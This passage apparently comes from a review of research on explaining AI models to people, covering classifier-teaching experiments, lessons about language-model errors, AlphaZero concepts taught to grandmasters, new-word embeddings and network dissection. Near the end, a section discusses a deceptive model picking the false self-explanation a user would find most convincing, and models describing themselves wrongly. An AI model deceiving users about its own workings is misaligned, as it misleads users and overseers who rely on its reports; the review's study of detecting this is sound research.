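Yang and colleagues ran such an experiment for their study of belief projection. The target model was based on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Each of 631 people looked at 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen. The classifier had labeled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. One option was always the classifier's label. The other was the true label if the classifier had been wrong, or a category it often confused with the true one if it had been right. The instructions described a robot that had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. People received no feedback, so they could learn about this particular robot only from the explanations.

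The conditions combined three kinds of information:

- The two categories had either their real names or the names "Category A" and "Category B".
- People saw no examples, or two helpful examples of each category, or two random ones.
- The pictures came without a saliency map (an overlay that marks which parts of a picture mattered most to the classifier), or with one in colour, or with one that blurred the unimportant parts.

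This gives 18 combinations. The experiment used 15 of them, leaving out the three with neither names nor examples because people could only have guessed. The coloured and blurred maps had similar effects, and the main analysis treats them as one.

To choose examples, the researchers needed a learner model that could judge a photograph d after seeing only four others. They gave it the classifier's own image-processing network, but let it learn the two categories from the four examples alone. Its probability of choosing the same label as the classifier is

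f(d|A) / (f(d|A) + f(d|B))

where A is the pair of examples for the classifier's label, B is the pair for the other label, and f measures how well the photograph fits in with a pair. If f is 0.06 for A and 0.02 for B, the learner agrees with the classifier with a probability of 0.75. This probability takes the place of the learner's posterior in the teaching equation. There were around 100 billion possible sets of four examples, so the program searched a million of them. Helpful sets had to score above 0.8. The "random" sets were not a plain random draw, because the researchers picked them to cover the whole range from 0 to 1 evenly. About half of them therefore pointed the learner towards the wrong label.

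To make the saliency maps, the program hid parts of each picture behind 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and recorded the probability the classifier gave the label with each mask. It then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the label more probable. Yang and colleagues describe this as Bayesian teaching with pixels as the examples. The calculation is almost identical to an existing method called RISE, which was developed without any theory of teaching.

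Belief projection is a person's assumption that the model will judge as they do. The researchers compared people with three imaginary agents. The first predicts the classifier's answers perfectly, and the second tosses a coin. The third recognises every picture correctly and always expects the classifier to do the same.

| | Fidelity when the classifier was right | Fidelity when it was wrong | Overall fidelity |
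|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect projector | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| People without explanations | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |
| People with full explanations | 78.90% | 43.98% | 55.04% |

The projector's 33% comes from the trial set, where the classifier was right only a third of the time. Without explanations, people were closest to the projector. They expected the classifier to be right far more often than it was and missed two-thirds of its mistakes.

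Seven raters had judged whether they could tell each pair of categories apart, as a measure of how familiar the pair was. The more familiar a pair was, the better people predicted the classifier's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors, which is further evidence of projection. Almost everyone can tell a barn from a flagpole, so few people expected the classifier to confuse them. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier is more likely to believe that the classifier couldn't either.

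Projecting is a reasonable strategy. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a person who recognises every picture and always projects will predict it correctly 90% of the time. The people in this experiment couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen the trials so that the classifier was wrong in two-thirds of them.

Full explanations (real names, helpful examples and maps) reliably raised fidelity by about five percentage points, to 55%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who recognised every picture and always predicted that the classifier would be wrong would have scored 67%.

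The overall improvement also depends on how often the classifier is wrong in the trials. People with explanations caught 11 more of every 100 mistakes, but predicted six fewer of every 100 correct answers. If those rates stayed the same for a classifier that was wrong only 10% of the time, explanations would reduce overall fidelity from 80% to 75%. They would improve it only if the classifier was wrong more than about 36% of the time. A lower overall score could still be worthwhile where an unnoticed mistake does much more harm than an unnecessary check, as in medicine.

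People may have learned to recognise the classifier's mistakes, or they may simply have become more suspicious of it. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′, which is zero for someone who cannot tell two kinds of trial apart and does not change if that person just gives one answer more often. Calculated roughly from the group averages, d′ is about 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them, which suggests that most of the change was a general readiness to expect mistakes. Guessing alone does not explain the change, because enough guessing to account for the drop in accuracy on the classifier's correct answers would have raised the detection of mistakes to only about 36%, not 44%.

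### What the examples and the maps contributed

Most of the improvement in spotting mistakes seems to have come from the saliency maps. Across conditions, maps raised people's odds of predicting a mistake by about half and cut their odds of predicting a correct answer by about 40%. In the barn photograph, the map showed that the weathervane had influenced the classifier more than the building had. A person who easily recognises a barn can see this as a sign that the classifier may be wrong. Maps also weakened the link between familiarity and people's predictions, which fits the idea that the maps made people rely less on their own view of the picture.

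Showing examples made no significant difference on average, whether the classifier was right or wrong. But compared with random sets, helpful sets roughly doubled people's odds of predicting the classifier's answer when it was right, with little or no effect when it was wrong. Examples were most useful when the classifier was right about an unfamiliar category, probably because a few labelled terriers can teach someone what to look for. Because about half of the random sets were misleading, part of the helpful sets' advantage may come from the harm done by misleading examples. Comparing helpful examples with none would help in deciding whether to show examples at all, but the main analysis combines helpful and random sets when it compares examples with none.

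Highlighting parts of a picture can also help people learn the true categories. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners With Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) gave learners feedback that marked the regions responsible for the correct label. On average, they did better in later tests on difficult categories than people taught with existing methods. The teacher in that task wants people to learn the right answer, so belief projection is not an obstacle. Explaining a classifier's mistake, however, means persuading people to predict an answer they can see is wrong.

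### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

Medical experts have strong opinions about X-rays, so studying them is a good way to test whether explanations can overcome projection. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, recruited a medical student and seven radiology residents. The target model was AlbuNet, a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It gives every pixel of an X-ray a probability of belonging to an affected region, and a simple rule with four adjustable numbers turns those probabilities into a yes or a no. The learner model used the same rule but set the four numbers from only four examples.

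Every set of examples contained a correctly detected case, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a missed case. The program scored 10,000 sets for each X-ray and chose from those that left the learner almost certain of the network's answer. The participants gave their own diagnosis, studied the examples, looked at a saliency map of the X-ray and then predicted what the network had decided. The network was wrong about half of the eight X-rays. On average, participants correctly predicted six of its eight decisions, and none predicted fewer than five. Their predictions still tracked the network's decisions after the analysis controlled for their own diagnoses.

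This score is better than the one in the experiment with ordinary photographs, but this experiment had no group without explanations, so nobody knows how much the explanations helped. The saliency map also showed the same pixel probabilities that the network bases its decision on, so a participant who saw a large bright patch could guess the answer without having learned anything general about the network.

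In another 16 trials, participants saw the network's decision and said whether they would certify the network for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%). Their decisions depended mainly on whether they agreed with the network. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified it despite a wrong answer, their reason was that it had got the right answer, so they had made the same mistake themselves. An expert who judges a model this way will catch its mistakes only if they already know the right answer.

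A few comments showed more complicated reasoning. Some participants refused to certify a decision they agreed with because the network had relied on the wrong part of the image or had done badly on similar cases, such as lungs that had been operated on before. Half of the certification trials showed examples and a map, and the other half showed only a map. Adding examples made no reliable difference to what people certified. Folke and colleagues acknowledge that eight participants and one disease are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

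### When the learner model is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested their staged teachers on people, who did not always learn as the student networks had. In one task, each concept was a group of lines with two typical lengths, such as 4 and 12, and the trained teacher showed one line close to each length. People then rated how likely five other lines were to belong to the group. They passed only if they rated the two lines of typical length as likely and the other three as unlikely. The 30 people who saw the teacher's examples passed on 18% of the concepts, compared with 8% for the 30 who saw random examples.

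Many people apparently took the two lines as the ends of a single range and concluded that a line of length 8 would fit very well. The student network could not have made this mistake, because it had trained only on concepts with two typical lengths. The best person in the teacher's group passed the test on 70% of the concepts, compared with 20% for the best person given random examples. So the teacher's examples may have worked well for the few people who guessed what kind of concept to look for.

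The task with coloured shapes went better. The 40 people who saw the teacher's examples classified 76% of new shapes correctly, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random examples. Guessing would have given 50%. Here too, people's expectations differed from the network's, because people gave colour too much weight.

All of these errors involve something that only the person or only the simulated learner treats as relevant. *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed* (Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem directly, using a classifier that learned logical rules about pictures of letters, which could be rotated or resized. The learner model assumes that people strongly prefer rules with a short logical form. Several studies with people tested the effect of telling them which features were essential. People identified the rules better from the framework's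 examples than from random ones.

Irrelevant features can make the learner's task much harder. Suppose a picture can contain any combination of four letters, and a rule accepts some combinations and rejects others. There are 16 combinations, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. A learner who thinks that size and rotation might matter too, with two possibilities for each, has to consider 64 combinations and 2^64 rules, or about 18 billion billion. Each labelled combination halves the number of rules that remain. A learner with no preference for simple rules therefore needs 16 examples to find the right one if they know that only the letters matter, and 64 otherwise. People do prefer simple rules, but "accept the large ones" is as simple as "accept the ones with an A". A teacher who assumes that people will ignore size may happen to show only large pictures with an A and small pictures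 without one, which fit both rules.

Designers can keep people from focusing on irrelevant features by telling them what to ignore, or by choosing examples in which all of those features vary, as Milli and colleagues did with pairs of coloured shapes. Either approach helps only if the designer knows which irrelevant features people will notice, and a photograph may have hundreds of them.

The best reply to the objection is that researchers can test an explicit learner model's predictions and find out where it is wrong. A designer who picks examples by intuition also has a theory of the learner, but nobody can test it. In Vong and colleagues' experiment, the simulated learner's probability of agreeing with the target model had a correlation of 0.49 with how often people agreed with it. The simulated learner is therefore a useful predictor, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation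 from case to case.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar check. When the classifier was right, people predicted its answers better from examples that the learner model rated more highly. When it was wrong, the ratings had no detectable relation to people's predictions. The method is therefore well calibrated to people, as the paper claims, only when the classifier is right. The failure may arise because the learner model used the classifier's own image-processing network. Four photographs can lead that network to classify a barn as a flagpole, even though a person would still recognize the barn.

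The researchers also asked 74 other people which of two pairs of examples had influenced the classifier's decision more. People chose the helpful pair over a random one 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and over a deliberately unhelpful one 64% of the time.

A few researchers have started from better models of how people learn. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, in *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, used a psychological model of category learning to look for the best examples for teaching geologists' rock types. Several of the model's predictions held up when they taught people, though they call the project "a work in progress". Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, object that most explanation methods give everyone the same explanation, and they adapt theirs to the user's expertise. This seems sensible given the familiarity results,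 since a dog breeder and someone who has never owned a dog bring different knowledge to the same pair of terriers.

### From classifiers to generators

These experiments suggest that carefully chosen examples can help people learn categories they do not already know, and that an algorithm can find such examples if its learner model is roughly right. The mixture-model study provides the most direct evidence for generators, because its target was a generative model. Even in that study, people sorted existing pictures and did not have to predict what the model would produce.

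People probably project onto generators too. When they predict a classifier's answer, they have their own answer to the same question. The equivalent for a generator would be to expect the pictures they would have drawn, or pictures that match the world as they know it. Someone who does this will be right about most of a good generator's output but wrong about its peculiarities, which an explanation should convey. The classifier experiments suggest that examples alone may not correct this, since helpful examples did little to improve people's predictions of mistakes.

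The saliency maps did more, but they are hard to apply to generators. They mark the parts of an input picture that led to a label, and a generator that starts from random numbers has no input picture. A similar method could measure which words of a prompt affect the output most. It is an open question whether this would make people less inclined to project their own beliefs onto the model.

The learner model is a bigger difficulty. For a classifier, the researchers could use the classifier's own network as the learner and retrain its last stage on a few examples. This does not work for a generator, because its network turns numbers into pictures, while a viewer draws conclusions from pictures.

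A suitable test could show people a prompt and two pictures and ask which kind of picture the generator produces more often. Researchers could check the answers by counting how often each kind appears in the generator's output. In half of the trials, the more common kind should be one that most people don't expect, so that people who project their own expectations onto the generator score no better than chance. The comparison group should see an ordinary random sample of the generator's output, because anyone who uses the generator sees that anyway.

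## Teaching people about language models

Nobody can predict a language model's exact words, but its users often only need to know whether its answer will be right. Researchers have therefore tried to teach people where a model fails, mostly by describing in words the kinds of question it gets wrong. A phrase like "multiplying fractions" covers many questions the learner has never seen and is harder to misread than a pair of pictures. A newer idea is to use the model itself as the teacher.

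### Finding errors worth a lesson

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into four stages. First, researchers collect a model's answers to many questions and split them into right and wrong. Second, a program looks for groups of questions where the errors concentrate, and a language model describes each group in a phrase. Third, users learn advice based on these phrases, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", with the help of practice questions. Fourth, the researchers test the users.

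Two numbers help to decide whether a group deserves a lesson. If G is the group, W the set of all questions the model got wrong and C the set it got right, then

coverage = (number of questions in both G and W) / (number in W)

error ratio = (number of questions in both G and W) / (number in both G and C)

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that the lesson would warn about. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group for every right one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 school mathematics questions and gets 200 wrong:

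| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversions with fractions | 50 | 40 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| All word problems | 120 | 380 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Converting pints to litres | 3 | 1 | 0.015 | 3.00 |

Only the first group makes a good lesson. A user who stopped using the model for word problems would avoid 120 errors but give up 380 right answers, and a lesson about pints would hardly ever apply. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three. They add that a lower threshold may make sense when errors are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

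### From examples to descriptions

In an early version of the method, people wrote the descriptions themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag asked online workers questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The workers could answer a question themselves or press a button to let an AI system answer it. The system was a simulation that was always right about some of its 11 topics and always wrong about the others, so the researchers knew what a correct lesson would be.

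Fifty workers went through nine teaching examples before the test. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, along with two contrasting examples and a list of typical words from similar passages. They then wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI. The 25 who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. The accurate group may have been better at the task to begin with, so teaching may not explain the whole gap. All 50 averaged 58.2, almost the same as the 57.6 averaged by another group that had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

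If half of the learners miss the pattern, an obvious remedy is to tell them what it is. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automates this step with a program called IntegrAI. The program takes data on when people rely on an AI system without any teaching, then looks for clusters of similar cases in which they would do better to rely on the system more or less than they do.

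A language model describes a cluster by comparing 15 examples from inside it with five from outside. The program then searches for the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the model writes a new description that takes both into account. One cluster contained night-time pictures of highways without cars. The first description didn't mention the absence of cars, because the picture captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The program then found an outside picture of a city street full of cars that fitted the description too well, and after another round the description specified an uncongested highway.

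In one experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image-recognition system. Those who had the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had no lessons. A second experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. People alone got 52.8% right and the model alone got 72.9%. People working with the model got 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them.

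This result is compatible with a modest benefit. Each of the two averages has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be between a loss of about five points and a gain of about four. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons did not help. The model had far more knowledge than the participants, and everyone also saw the model's one-sentence explanation of its answer. Many of these explanations included a statement that the question or the options were unclear, so participants already had a warning.

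### Why the lessons seemed to fail

Stringham and colleagues looked for the fault at each stage. They first used labels that came with the questions to check whether GPT-3.5-turbo's errors formed any groups worth teaching, and found that they did. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required, five skills passed the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of the errors. Two of the MMLU health subjects also passed and accounted for 36.7% of the health errors. Every subject in MMLU mathematics passed, so people could simply have been taught not to use the model for mathematics.

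Stringham and colleagues then tested whether a program could find these groups without the labels. They had a language model rate how well each generated description matched a known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. IntegrAI's best average was 3.25. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, reached 4.47 on MMLU mathematics. For abstract algebra, the simpler method named advanced concepts "such as field extensions, eigenvectors, or cyclic groups", while IntegrAI produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", a description of little use to a user.

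However, the simple method was not reliably better. Both methods scored 3.00 on the school problems that GPT-4o got wrong. The ratings also measure only how many of the known patterns a method recovers, so a method that added several false patterns would not lose points, even though a user would learn those too.

In the last stage, joint accuracy could have missed what people learned. Someone taught not to trust the model on virology may still answer a virology question wrongly if they don't know the subject. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people only whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, with "uncertain" as a third option. The participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, which covered both strengths and weaknesses, and went through the same questions again in a new order.

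Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large compared with how much it varied between people (Cohen's d = 0.88). People without a graduate background in computer science gained more, 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the others. The average hides big differences between subjects:

| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
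|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions that matched no lesson | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The collapse on moral scenarios probably happened because participants had learned that the model does well on sociology questions, and many seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology. They expected the model to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. Their earlier suspicion was right, since the model was weak on moral scenarios, so a user who had no lessons would be safer in this subject.

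The last row of the table makes the overall gain look better than it was. The right response to questions that no lesson covered was "uncertain", and before the teaching nobody could have known which questions those were. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning how the test worked rather than how the model did.

The study also had no control group that saw the same 20 questions twice without lessons, so a little of the improvement might have come from repetition. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because a pilot with online workers had produced too many nonsensical or confused answers. So the result is good evidence that people can remember and apply short descriptions of a model's weaknesses, but weak evidence about how much this helps ordinary users.

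### Learning from practice

People also learn about a system's errors by using it. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, using Whisper, a model that can turn French speech into English text. They built a game around 16 passages, each with a multiple-choice question that a separate language model answered from the translation. For every sentence, participants could keep Whisper's translation or ask for a professional one.

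A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence the participant replaced with a professional translation. With four sentences, replacing one left nine points and replacing all four left none. A wrong answer lost six points. To do well, a participant had to find the one sentence whose mistranslation would lead to a wrong answer and replace only that one. This tests prediction more realistically than asking whether a translation is good, since many small errors do no harm.

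The 45 participants' average score rose during the game. People with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers were already good at the start. Those with only basic French did not improve. They asked for more and more professional translations to avoid the penalty, which suggests they had not learned to tell which sentences were wrong.

Participants quickly learned to recognise incomplete or unnatural sentences and errors caused by similar sounds or noise. They were slowest to learn that topic mattered, even though they knew that every passage was about either sports or science and most of the faulty translations were about sports. The descriptions in the MMLU experiments were about topic. Practice and descriptions may therefore suit different kinds of error, since people can see for themselves that a sentence breaks off halfway but have to be told that the error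 rate is higher in one subject.

### How long a lesson stays true

A lesson about a model's errors goes out of date when the model changes. On the same school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills above the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo but only one for its successor, GPT-4o. That one skill accounted for 11.2% of GPT-4o's errors. Someone who had learned the five lessons and then switched to GPT-4o would have avoided using it for at least four kinds of problem without good reason. Both models are now well out of date, so the lessons from the experiments with people describe a system that hardly anyone still uses.

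Users who find that an old warning no longer applies to a new model may stop paying attention to the other warnings. If the new model fails in new places, lessons about the old model's strengths are as unsafe as the one that misled people about moral scenarios. None of these studies followed the same people from one version of a model to the next, so none measured how quickly people unlearn a pattern.

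The patterns are also harder to find and less useful when the model is better. Suppose a model gets 2% of questions wrong overall but 20% wrong in one group. The error ratio in that group is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so a user who avoided the model there would give up four right answers for every error avoided. It would be better to check the model's answers in that group than to avoid using it. The model would also make only about 20 errors on a set of 1,000 questions, too few to reveal several distinct groups.

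Automatic discovery makes it easy to write new lessons for every version, but users still have to learn them. A model that could explain its current behaviour on request would avoid this problem, if its explanations were true.

### Models that teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes agentic interpretability, in which a language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it through a conversation over several turns. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to choose what to explain next. The paper contrasts this with inspective methods, such as dissection, in which researchers examine the internals of a model that takes no active part.

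The proposal addresses the weakest point of Bayesian teaching, which is that the designer has to specify the learner model before the lesson begins. In the experiments with images, that model was often wrong. A conversational teacher can ask a question, notice a misunderstanding and try another explanation. If a user mentions early on that they have never studied string theory, the language model can account for this in the rest of the conversation.

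This flexibility makes the method difficult to evaluate. The user's replies are part of the explanation, so no two people get the same one, and researchers cannot easily repeat a conversation or change one thing about it while keeping the rest constant. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could partly stand in for the user. Milli and colleagues' work on teacher and student networks is a reason for caution, because one network can successfully teach another with examples that mean nothing to a person.

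Conversation also gives an incomplete account of a model, since it covers only what comes up. Kim and colleagues accept this trade-off and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals. Their paper is a proposal with mostly hypothetical examples of agentic interpretability. Two experiments by overlapping groups have tested parts of the idea.

### Chess concepts for grandmasters

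In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn concepts that only a machine had learned. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. AlphaZero is not a language model and cannot hold a conversation, so the researchers had to extract its concepts and choose the examples for teaching them.

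They represented a concept as a list of weights v, with one weight for each number in a layer's activity z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a position's score for the concept, v · z. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred (+) with ones it rejected (−) and looked for weights such that

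v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every step. For a concept that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights can satisfy these conditions, so they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero.

Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching, and Schut and colleagues removed them with two filters. The first used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter checked whether the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept better than its activity on human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100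 of the original concepts.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases. They first attempted puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, and the grandmasters received no names or descriptions for the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the score measures fidelity, as in the classifier experiments.

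| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, to attack a knight, and retreated to the grandmaster's square only after the opponent had pushed a pawn to drive the bishop away. That pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four new ones afterwards. Grandmasters described such ideas as "something new" and "not natural". They had first chosen moves that followed human principles, like the people who expected a classifier to judge as they do.

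Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but it is much less certain than the reported error implies.

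It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have understood the particular concepts, or they may only have noticed that the puzzles had strange solutions and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They had ruled out a general effect in the earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions for comparison. The human experiment had no such comparison, so grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions might have improved just as much.

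The study shows that people can get better at predicting a model without anyone explaining its behaviour in words. The researchers found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess program with a language model's abilities that could talk a player through such a concept and choose puzzles to match the player's progress.

### New words for a model's concepts

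If a concept has no name, a model and its users could share a new word for it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add such words to a language model's vocabulary in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers train only the new word's embedding and keep the rest of the model fixed, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" followed by answers with the desired property. They use 2,100 training examples for each word and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B-IT.

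The new words worked well. In tests of seven properties, such as being short, flattering or wrong, they moved the model an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training answers.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the words meant. It often gave a sensible definition, although it had never been given one for any of them. For the word that produced long answers, its synonyms included "detailed", "lengthy" and "voluminous". To test the descriptions, the researchers put each one into the request in place of the new word and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this test plug-in evaluation. Longer descriptions scored 83% on average, but the model's first synonym scored only 25%.

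One surprising synonym was "lack", which the model gave for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, 65% of the way to the training average. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because models respond to them reliably but people see no connection.

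A description can therefore pass the plug-in test and still teach a person nothing, or even mislead them. The model described its word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with cut-off sentences and random characters. But the training answers were wrong, which is different from being incomplete or meaningless. A person who relied on this description would watch for gibberish and might accept a fluent answer that was false. Yet the long description the researchers tested for this concept scored 127%, meaning it made the answers even more wrong than the training examples.

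The opposite failure also occurred, in which the model learned a habit but could not describe it well. One new word made the model use "like" so often that it accounted for about 9% of all words in the training answers. Anyone who read a few of these answers would notice the habit. The new word scored 103%, but the model's long description of it scored only 32%.

### When a model is wrong about itself

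Kim and colleagues discuss the most obvious objection to letting a model teach people about itself, which is that the model may not cooperate. A deceptive model could use what it knows about a user to choose the false explanation that user would find most convincing, and this danger grows as the model gets better at teaching.

Their main reply, written in 2025, is that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, open deception, so researchers should learn from them while that lasts. They concede that conversation may be the wrong tool for models that do deceive successfully. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers change its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see for themselves.

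The reply about timing barely addresses models that are honest but mistaken, and Hewitt and colleagues' results show that such mistakes already happen. Questioning a model during an intervention could expose these mistakes but not their cause. If a model's explanation does not fit what happens when researchers switch off some of its units, the model may be lying, or it may have no access to the relevant part of its computation. Either way, users need a way to check the explanation without relying on the model's word. The plug-in test is one such check for descriptions of a single behaviour, and tools that turn a model's internal activity into text may provide another.

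There is much less evidence from people. In the 2023 MMLU experiment, every participant saw GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations along with its answers, so we can't tell what effect the explanations had. The researchers suggest that the explanations warned people about errors. This is plausible, but testing it would require a group that saw only the answers.

Han and colleagues made such a comparison, using a simple kind of self-explanation. Some participants also saw Whisper's own transcription of the French speech, which could show that it had misrecognized a word. Others saw likely errors highlighted by a separate program, and the rest saw only the translation.

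| Help | Final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.87 | 64.58% |
| Whisper's transcription | 49.80 | 67.99% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.53 | 70.00% |

People with highlighting got the most answers right but earned the fewest points, because they tended to pay for a professional translation of anything that was marked instead of judging which errors mattered. The transcription helped only some people be more selective. Participants with intermediate French scored an average of 56.67 with the transcription and 30.00 without any help. Fluent speakers scored an average of 54.20 with it and 71.00 without, perhaps because they read the text instead of listening carefully.

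These subgroups had only five or six people each, so the differences between them are rough estimates. The transcription was also on the screen throughout the game. It helped some people spot errors in the translation, but the scores don't measure whether they would have predicted Whisper's errors any better once the transcription was gone.

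## Matching units to visible objects

A language model's description of itself can be wrong, and people can draw the wrong conclusion from good examples. Dissection instead starts from the activity of a network's units, which anyone with a copy of the model can record. The first step is to name each unit by checking what appears in the picture where that unit is active.

### From a feature map to a label

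Bau and colleagues introduced the procedure for GANs in 2018. It has five steps:

1. The generator produces about 1,000 images from random latent vectors, and a program records every unit's feature map for each image.
2. The program enlarges the feature maps to the size of the image. In layer 4, for example, it stretches an 8 × 8 grid over 256 × 256 pixels, so each cell spreads over a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels.
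3. It applies a threshold to the enlarged map. The pixels with values above the threshold form the unit's mask.
4. A separate segmentation network, which has learned from labelled photographs, marks the pixels of the generated image that belong to each concept, such as "table" or "lamp".
5. The program computes the IoU (intersection over union) of the mask and each concept's pixels, and labels the unit with the concept that scores highest.

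Unlike the photographs in the 2017 version, generated images have no labels, so the GAN version needs the segmentation network.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 30 pixels, a table covers 40, and they share 20. Together they cover 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 pixels, so the IoU is 20/50 = 0.40. With more than one image, the program adds up the shared and combined areas over all the images before dividing. If a second image has no table but the unit's mask covers 10 pixels of it, the shared area is still 20, the combined area rises to 60, and the IoU falls to 0.33. A unit's IoU is therefore lower both when it misses parts of tables and when it is active where there are none.

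A unit that covered exactly the top half of every table would score only 0.5 for "table". To find such units, the program also treats the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as concepts, so this unit would score 1 for "top of table".

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use an imaginary unit to show why simpler measures than IoU can mislead. The unit is active for pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four possible labels score as follows:

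| Label | Share of the unit's active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure, recall, gives "animal" the same score as "pet". The second, precision, gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pet". Only IoU picks out the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on real units. They randomly removed half of a concept's labels, or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A reliable measure's score should fall in both cases, and IoU was one of only five that passed.

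### Choosing a threshold and a cut-off

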